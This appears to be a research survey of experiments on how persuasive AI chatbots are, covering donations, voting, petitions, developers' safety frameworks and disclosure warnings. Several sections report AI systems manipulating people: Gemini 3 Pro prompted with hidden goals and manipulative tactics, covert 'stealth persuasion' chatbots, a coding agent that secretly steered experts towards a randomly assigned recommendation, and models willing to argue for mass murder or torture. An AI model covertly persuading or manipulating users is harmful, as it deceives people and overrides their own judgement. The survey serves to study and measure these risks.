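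Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%. The difference of 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) is about 15 pence per person. The share of people persuaded to give something was 6.0 points higher for Claude than for the canvassers, but more of the difference came from larger gifts among those who gave. The result may not carry over to a monthly payment or a conversation on the doorstep, because people part easily with a pound they have just received and canvassers normally raise money face to face.

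In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3pp to 0.4pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5pp. Because some of the AI's effect lasted for months, it is hard to explain as participants being polite to the researchers.

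The donation effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. Participants received another £1, and neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave significantly more than the control group. The follow-up tested only whether the effect of a single conversation lasted. Someone who talks to a persuasive model every week might keep more of the effect, or might grow resistant, as the quiz takers did.

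### Voters and political ads

Most of these experiments concern policies on which many people have no firm view. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested a harder case, using chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. They exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they knew it would try to persuade them.

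The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. These results fit the idea that people move less on subjects they have already heard a lot about, such as Donald Trump. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones.

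Waldron describes the 3.9 points as roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, which puts those ads at about 1 point. By that measure, the pro-Trump chatbot was only about one and a half times as effective as an ad. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, give the average effect of the American conversations as 2 to 3 points. They estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than 1 point, and report that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month.

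These comparisons with ads use results from different years and measure the effect per person reached. An ad lasts perhaps 30 seconds and appears whether or not anyone wants it, while a conversation takes several minutes of willing attention. The comparisons don't show whether many voters would give that attention without being paid. A conversation that is four times as effective as an ad is worth far less to a campaign if it reaches only a hundredth as many people.

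### Changing minds and getting people to act

An opinion rated on a scale matters politically mainly if it leads someone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

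A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. Both figures measure the change in how many people acted rather than the average change in how much they agreed.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few points, a moderate correlation is still possible in both cases. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, and measurement noise would pull the estimates towards zero.

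Of the eight prompts, the one telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine every strategy added 23.7. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but not with signing (r = −0.15).

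Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's attitudes and getting them to act are different tasks. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Those supporters needed encouragement more than another argument. If that is right, knowing how attitude change grows with model size doesn't help much in predicting how many people future models could mobilize, and nobody has measured how the effect on actions grows.

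### Whether models jumped past the experts

Human experts provide a fixed benchmark for detecting an abrupt change. The debaters reached 8.3pp before coaching and 9.7pp after it. In the 2025 conversation study, the openly available Llama 3 405B reached 8.7pp with ordinary post-training, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 10.4pp with the information prompt. If results from the two studies are comparable, some models were already at expert level before anyone tested them against experts.

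The newer models weren't much more persuasive than the older ones either. The AI persuaders of 2025 and 2026 averaged about 13 to 14pp, while GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o each exceeded 15pp with the information prompt. These averages don't suggest a jump, though different issues and a mixture of stronger and weaker models could hide some progress. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best of their six models, but their main analyses pool the models and don't relate persuasiveness to size. The expert study therefore can't show how persuasiveness was changing with scale when models passed the debaters.

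In the published research, the models' move from parity with human persuaders to an advantage looks more sudden than it was, largely because the contests changed. In the early studies, models and people wrote texts of similar length. Later studies let models write as much and as fast as they could. When a 2026 study limited both length and speed, models again only matched people, even though the models were several generations newer and the people were among the best debaters in the world.

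Even if persuasiveness rises smoothly, the consequences can be abrupt once models pass a human benchmark. A charity has a reason to keep paying professional canvassers £140 an hour for typed conversations while they are slightly better than a model. Once the model is better, the charity loses that reason, and the number of conversations no longer depends on how many skilled people it can hire.

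## Simulated listeners and developers' release tests

Developers want to know how persuasive a model is before they release it, and experiments on people are slow and expensive. Suppose a new model has ten times the training compute of its predecessor and is therefore 1.6 percentage points (pp) more persuasive, as the British conversation experiments suggest. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

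2 × (2.8 × 30 / 1.6)² ≈ 5,500 people

for each model. Adjusting for people's initial views might halve that number, but developers release new models and versions every few months. There are also experiments they can't ethically run, such as testing whether a model could talk someone into terrorism. They have therefore looked for tests that need few people or none.

### One model persuading another

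In a simulated test, one model argues for a claim and a second model plays the listener. The listener rates its agreement with the claim before and after the argument, and the researcher treats the difference as the persuasive effect.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds such a test on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a speaker who chooses what evidence a rational listener will see. For example, a minister might think a policy has a 30% chance of working and be willing to back it only at 50% or more. Her adviser designs a trial that always succeeds if the policy works, and succeeds three times in seven if it doesn't. The trial then succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a success raises her belief to 0.3/0.6 = 50%. She backs the policy 60% of the time, although nobody has lied to her. Her average belief is still 0.6 ×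 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. In this theory, a speaker can change a rational listener's decisions but not her average belief.

Cheng and You had seven models argue for claims from four collections of debates and arguments. The listener was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. The table shows how many steps the listener moved on average.

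| Persuading model | After one round | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness improves with model size, and the gaps between models widen over three rounds. But the two Llama models, which offer the closest test of size alone, score nearly the same even though one has nine times as many parameters. The biggest gains came from models that other developers had post-trained with their own methods.

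The simulated listener also behaved unlike people. GPT-4o moved it ten times as far in three rounds as in one, but among British participants, a whole conversation with GPT-4o was only about one and a half times as persuasive as a single message. The simulated listener also moved further than the theory predicts for a rational one. A rational listener that starts with accurate expectations and always chooses the step nearest to its average belief would move less than one step on average, whereas DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama model by 1.27 steps.

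The results depended heavily on which model played the listener. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener by 0.23 steps, a Qwen listener by 0.71 and a Mistral listener by 1.48. Cheng and You had 45 people judge the Llama listener's reactions, which they found reasonable on the whole. That is a weaker check than asking whether people would have reacted the same way.

A master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), found even less benefit from size. Roy gave nine models invented personas, such as a Ghanaian fisherman, and had them argue with one another about propaganda statements. To measure changes in belief, Roy compared the probabilities that the listener model assigned to possible answers before and after the argument. The score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a shift away from the speaker's position counts the same as an equal shift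 toward it.

Within the Qwen1.5 family, larger models were only marginally more persuasive than smaller ones, and sometimes slightly less. The listener mattered far more. The 7-billion-parameter model changed its answers the most, while the 14-billion one hardly changed them whichever model was arguing. Across all nine models, the most persuadable listener changed its answers about six times as much, on average, as the least persuadable. The best persuader caused only about 26% more change than the worst.

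Roy ranked the four Qwen models, from most to least persuasive, as 1.8, 4, 14 and 7 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same four sizes on British participants and found exactly the reverse order. The two studies used different post-training and different tasks, and the gaps in Roy's ranking are small. Still, a developer who relied on Roy's simulated test would have picked the model that British participants found least persuasive as the most persuasive.

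Anthropic had tried this shortcut alongside its 2024 human experiment, and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments. It suggested that models may overrate their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. Newer models may do better, and training on human reactions seems to help, as it did for the British reward model. But neither 2025 study compared its simulated shifts with those of people who had read the same arguments. Anthropic published its arguments with their human scores, so a first comparison would be easy. Without one, I would not use simulated gains to estimate how fast models become more persuasive to people with scale.

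### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

Several AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The beta version of OpenAI's framework rated models from low to critical on four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion after testing it against professional writers.

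OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, without frontier AI.
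- The harm is immediate or can't be remedied.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework and that many of the risks of persuasion need society-wide solutions. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Persuasion meets the criterion of measurability better than most risks, but it fits the other criteria poorly. A shift in opinion of a few points a year does no immediate harm and leaves opponents time to respond. A swung election could do enormous damage that nobody can count in deaths or dollars. Criteria like these tend to exclude harm that builds up gradually, and the scaling experiments suggest that harm from persuasion would build up this way.

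The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion even as a research category, the company's label for risks that need more study before it can track them. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities in its own framework in September 2025. The definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. The definition sets no number of percentage points for "substantially", and a smoothly rising curve has no natural threshold, so someone has to decide whether a change of 10 points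 is enough or whether it takes 15.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out what happens as a model approaches the threshold. Early-warning tests have an alert level below the threshold, and a model that reaches the alert level triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model reaches the threshold, the company may release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, informs this judgement. The company must also judge either that it protects the model's weights well enough against theft or that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

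These requirements leave DeepMind a lot of discretion. It may consider what rival models can already do, so it could judge that a manipulative model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already on the market. The 2026 version introduced a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe risks, but that tier doesn't cover manipulation. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

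### Gemini 3 Pro against one-sided reading

Akbulut and colleagues report the most detailed public results behind any such threshold, for Gemini 3 Pro. Their 10,101 participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive them. The rest talked to a model that was also told to use manipulative tactics.

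The table gives the share of people who did what each row describes. The "changed sides" rows include only people who initially leaned against the position that the cards or the model favoured. The last column compares the odds for the manipulative model with those for the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
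| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: invested a real bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

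The finance results are large, considering that the comparison group had also read one-sided material. But in every domain, the model changed what people did with their money much less than it changed their opinions.

Results differed between domains partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were already persuasive and left the model less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model repetitive on health. Results varied by country too, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single figure for how manipulative Gemini 3 Pro is would therefore mean little.

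The study also measured propensity by having a second model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal, yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

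The model that judged whether replies contained cues was right on 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. When Akbulut and colleagues ran the test with simulated participants, the share of replies with cues rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. They attribute this mainly to simulated participants behaving differently from real ones in conversation. If so, replacing people with models distorts the measurement of propensity as well as efficacy.

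### Willingness to argue for anything

A model's willingness to attempt persuasion is easier to test, because nobody has to be persuaded. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, instructs models to persuade a user of claims ranging from harmless to plainly criminal, and counts how often they try. Frontier models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but in August 2025 many would argue that someone else should commit one.

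*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. On topics such as mass murder, torture and child sexual abuse, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%. Compliance had risen and fallen across successive releases of Gemini 2.5, with no clear trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous generations the Flash models had complied more often than the Pro models.

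Settings affected the results almost as much as the model release did. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25% of the time when set to reason at length. Its predecessor's rate was 35%, so how much worse the newer model is, and perhaps whether it is worse at all, depends on how people run it. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which urged the model to argue as if its life depended on it, lowered the rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning setting.

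Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the error bars were so wide that the difference was not significant. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective as well, which is a reasonable guess, but results this imprecise are also compatible with no change. A release test with too few participants can miss the gradual growth that the scaling experiments found.

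Efficacy does not always grow smoothly between commercial releases, as the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o showed. But the change in propensity was far larger. Suppose a new model moves people by 10 points where the old one moved them by 8, and agrees to 90% of harmful requests where the old one agreed to 35%. For the same number of requests, the total shift in opinion grows by a factor of

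(10 / 8) × (90 / 35) ≈ 3.2,

and most of that comes from compliance. The calculation overstates the effect on determined users, who could rephrase a refused request or switch to a more compliant model. For everyone else, the risk can triple or almost vanish with one round of post-training, and a curve of efficacy against compute would give no warning of either.

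## Persuasion outside the survey experiment

Nearly all participants in these experiments had agreed to read an argument or talk to a chatbot, usually for pay. Outside them, most people open a chatbot for help with something like an email or a recipe, so a campaign that hopes to persuade them has to get their attention first. How far public opinion moves therefore depends on how many people a persuader reaches, how often, and whether they engage. The growth curves don't account for this exposure because the researchers supplied it.

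### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The most direct evidence about ordinary use is a preregistered field experiment from November 2026. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

- A custom-built chatbot practised stealth persuasion, which slips arguments into ordinary chatbot use. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the participant's existing view.
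- An unmodified chatbot made no attempt to persuade.
- Participants used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation of overt persuasion, openly devoted to changing their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a binary measure of support for the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the shifts in attitude would be about 1 and 11 points on that scale, so the overt conversation was about as persuasive as those in the British experiments.

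In the overt condition, similar people changed their views on the same policy a lot after one conversation. So the small stealth effect probably doesn't mean that nobody changes their mind on this policy, or that Kalla recruited unusually stubborn people.

The stealth estimate is small but not very precise. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for people's initial views, the standard error would be √(2/1,053), or about 0.044 standard deviations, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.05 to 0.12. Adjustment would narrow the interval, but even the top of the unadjusted interval is only a third of the overt effect.

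There are two possible reasons for such a small average. Perhaps the policy rarely came up, or perhaps it came up often and the chatbot's arguments did little. If q is the share of participants who ever discussed the policy with their chatbot, and e is the average effect on those who did, then

q × e = 0.034.

If stealth arguments worked as well as the overt conversation (e = 0.36), the whole result could come from only 9% of participants discussing the policy. If half of them discussed it, the average effect on those who did would be only about 0.07. The averages are consistent with both possibilities, and telling them apart requires a count of how often the topic arose.

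Kalla emphasizes exposure, arguing that survey experiments overstate the risk because chatbots can't force users into an overtly persuasive conversation. Low exposure probably explains a good deal, since few people have a reason to bring up one particular economic policy with a chatbot. But each exchange probably had a weaker effect too, because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't answer a passing remark about taxes with two dozen facts for one side, as the most persuasive chatbots do.

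The design allows a fairly clean test of this. The stealth chatbot waited for the policy to come up, so it could not have influenced whether a user raised it the first time. Users who raised the policy with the unmodified chatbot are therefore a fair comparison group for those who raised it with the stealth chatbot. The difference between the two groups would give e directly.

Timing may also have widened the gap, because the overt conversation came at the end, when some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. If the overt effect of 0.36 faded as fast as the conversation effects in the British follow-up, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

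### Attention as the bottleneck

Two essays from the autumn of 2026 generalize from results like these. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an established opinion is harder still. The best evidence that AI can persuade comes from researchers who paid people to talk with a chatbot, so they didn't have to win participants' attention. David Rand, who co-wrote the study of voters in three countries, likewise calls getting people to engage a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

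*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* aims to estimate the cost of getting people's attention. It builds on an older idea from political science that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. In the first of its two experiments, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for a policy on immigrant students by about 13 percentage points (pp), of which about 5 remained a month later. The team then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside a survey.

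| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The two Meta figures come from real advertising campaigns. In the first, the team spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Running the model added about five cents per conversation, so almost all of the cost was for getting users' attention. The journal version of the paper, which Simon cites, gives a range of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

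This looks like a win for the chatbot, but it depends on two very different assumptions. The team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the team used the lowest, 1%. For the chatbot it assumed 100%. With a lasting survey effect of 5 points and a cost of five cents per view, the cost of an ad per persuaded voter is

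$0.05 / (0.05 × d) = $1 / d,

where d is the share of the effect that survives. At 1% that is $100, but at the median estimate of 14% it is about $7. Chatbots are cheaper only if d is below about 2%. If their own effect also shrank to 14%, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

The team acknowledges that its assumptions are conservative for ads and may favor chatbots. It also compared transcripts and found signs that people who came through Meta were less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those on the survey panel. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that most of the cost of persuasion is in getting people's attention than that AI is the cheaper way to persuade them.

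Better models will change this less than one might expect. Doubling the effect halves the cost per persuaded voter, and Chen and colleagues found in their later experiments that newer models outperform campaign ads among people who see either. But a conversation bought at these prices would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points to match an ad at $7.

Getting large numbers of people to talk to the model is a separate problem. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad with the $1 offer, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American members, so talking to every one of them would persuade 5,500 voters.

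Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in real politics and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the November 2026 US midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. He also reports that few voters answered texts from campaign chatbots, and that covert foreign accounts attracted hardly any real readers.

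The election results are the weakest part of this case. Ads made with AI are still ads, so their failure is little evidence about conversations. Polls miss for many reasons, including who turns out to vote, and a party may spend more because it expects to lose. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how Republicans would have done without the ads. The low response to campaign chatbots is better evidence because it measures attention directly.

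Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" for reasons beyond attention. Participants may hold their views weakly, they let the model write long paragraphs, and they trust it by default. An experiment supports the point about trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read a short message describing it as biased against their party. In a real campaign, opponents would have good reason to spread that message.

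People may also resent being contacted. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about an issue they cared about. It describes one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. Either penalty could hurt the campaign even if the person never replies, and an experiment that measures only attitude change would miss it.

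### When the user asks for advice

The attention argument is strongest for a campaign trying to reach strangers and much weaker when users bring the question themselves. Kalla's experiment used a chatbot built for the study and covered one economic policy, on which participants already had a view. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose or whether to see a doctor has already given it their attention, and often has no firm opinion to defend.

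A small trial by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme suggests how large the influence can then be. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the analysis of cause and effect in data, to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. A coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four choices of method and on the final recommendation. The agent argued honestly for its side, but participants did not know about the coin toss.

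Participants followed the agent on 86% of the choices of method, where chance would have given 50%. The agent's leanings on those choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's talking points when they explained their decisions, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

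This too was covert influence during a working session. It was far stronger than in Kalla's experiment, probably because every participant faced the decisions on which the agent had a leaning, and the evidence supported either option. Some participants may have gone along to save effort, which would not register as persuasion on a scale of agreement, but the analysis still came out in line with the agent's randomly assigned leaning.

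Advice can also change what people do with little change in what they understand. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. Most asked about their household budget, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged, so a study that measured only beliefs would have missed most of the effect.

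Both trials recruited their participants, so they don't show how often such influence occurs in daily life. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) approaches that question by auditing what models do in everyday conversations when nobody has told them to persuade. The researchers took 40 popular questions from four Reddit forums covering mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of things. They had five models answer simulated users who replied in 15 styles, from venting to arguing. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked all the answers, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques.

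At least one persuasion technique appeared in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 answers, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same questions. The most common was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' answers and 22.6% of the human ones. Framing, or presenting the matter in a particular light, came second at 34.3%. The models used encouragement more often on mental health questions, in 53.1% of answers compared with 19.6% overall.

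The near-100% figure reflects the breadth of the categories more than it reflects danger. An answer that gives a reason for its advice contains a logical appeal, and removing the reason would make the answer worse. Models also tend to write longer answers than people on Reddit, so a technique has more chances to appear. The audit didn't test the answers on people, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind.

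Language models may have little effect on people's political views unless they are instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared conversations in which a model informed people with ones in which it was told to argue a side. The model changed people's views when it argued but had no detectable effect when it only informed them. The estimate for the informing conversations was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance. Models can therefore use persuasive techniques widely and still have a negligible effect on political views.

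The largest gap in the evidence concerns opinions that nobody surveys and people who have grown attached to a companion chatbot. Eight weeks with a study's chatbot reveal little about such people. The *Framework* paper expects chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but adds that sustaining such long use would be expensive for a campaign. A company whose product people already use every day would not have that expense. A chatbot with a consistent slant on diet, medicine or which news to trust could also shift views on subjects that come up far more often than economic policy, without any study measuring the change.

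Small effects can also add up for whoever controls a popular chatbot. If the 1-point shift in Kalla's experiment were real and applied to 100 million users, it would change the position of a million people at no advertising cost. This is only an illustration, since the true effect may be zero. Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would largely cancel out in an evenly divided population, whereas an owner with a cause would push everyone the same way.

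### Disclosing intent and brief warnings

Knowing that a persuader is at work changes how people respond, and regulators have begun to require some disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has obliged providers of chatbots to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that is enough. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, and only the surrounding page differed:

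| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group realized this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. In the *Framework* experiments, a chatbot that posed as a human was likewise no more persuasive than one that called itself an AI.

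Revealing the aim and instructions cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). At the pooled scaling slope from the British experiments, a developer would need to increase training compute more than 10,000-fold to offset that reduction. The comparison is rough, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. But it shows that the circumstances of a conversation can matter a lot relative to the size of the model.

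The disclosure also quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide its goal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning that a campaign wants to persuade you from the effect of learning that it meant to do so secretly. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges before moving on. In real life, some people would read the disclosure and leave, so disclosure would reduce exposure as well as the effect of the conversation.

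A more general warning may work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt the models to persuade, and that the models may selectively present one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. In the pooled data, the warnings reduced belief change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

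The headline reduction of 48.1% depends on how one combines the results. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests that warnings reduced the change by about a quarter rather than a half. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warnings clearly helped, but the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval around 48.1% implies.

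In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would argue for. This reduced belief change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, a difference well within chance. Together with the British result, this suggests that telling people a chatbot may have a motive reduces persuasion, while telling them it is a machine does not. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in AI overall. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warnings also weaken persuasion that corrects false beliefs, such as belief in conspiracy theories.

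Neither measure makes people immune. The disclosed chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points, and Kalla's overt conversation also had a large effect. Disclosure depends on the persuader telling the truth, so it is least likely when persuasion is covert. A school or a newspaper could give the general warning without the persuader's cooperation, but participants read it just before they started talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that a disclosure may become less effective once people have seen it many times.

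## Agents that choose whom to contact and when

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers found the listener, started the conversation and decided when it ended. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions by itself over many steps, could do this for a persuader. It could look for people who care about an issue, write to them first, follow up a week later, test different openings and run hundreds of accounts at once.

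Agents could increase persuasion in two ways. They might shift opinions more in each conversation, perhaps because they know the listener better or have gained some trust. Or they might hold many more conversations, each about as persuasive as before. Testing the first requires measuring opinions, while testing the second mostly requires counting how many people reply.

Burtell and Woodside described most of these advantages in 2023. They compared an AI that drafts many replies to a politician with a team of speechwriters. A doctor who tells a patient to exercise may not see that patient again for months, they pointed out, but an AI could check in as often as works best and adjust its message using what it had learned from every other patient. Later studies bear on most of their list:

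| Suggested advantage | Evidence since 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Drafting many replies and sending the best | Choosing among 12 or 20 drafts added 2.3pp for two open models and 0.6pp for commercial ones |
| Learning from earlier conversations | The reward model that chose those drafts had learned from 56,283 conversations, so the same gains cover both advantages |
| Never getting tired | In a ten-question quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as listeners apparently grew wary |
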